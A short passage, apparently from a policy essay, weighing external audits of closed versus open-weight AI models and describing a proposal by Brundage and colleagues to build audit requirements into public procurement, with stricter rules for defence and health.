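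Defenders of closed models can argue in response that a few evaluators with deep access, including to the training records, may learn more than thousands of people who have only the weights. That could well be true if the evaluators can choose what they examine and publish what they find, which current agreements only partly allow. A developer could also combine the two approaches by publishing its weights and letting auditors inspect its training data in confidence.

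Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audit requirements into public procurement, with stricter rules for defence and health. These requirements could apply to any model, whatever its country of origin or type of release. Developers of open-weight models would have to supply records they now keep private, and developers of closed models would have to let outsiders examine their weights.
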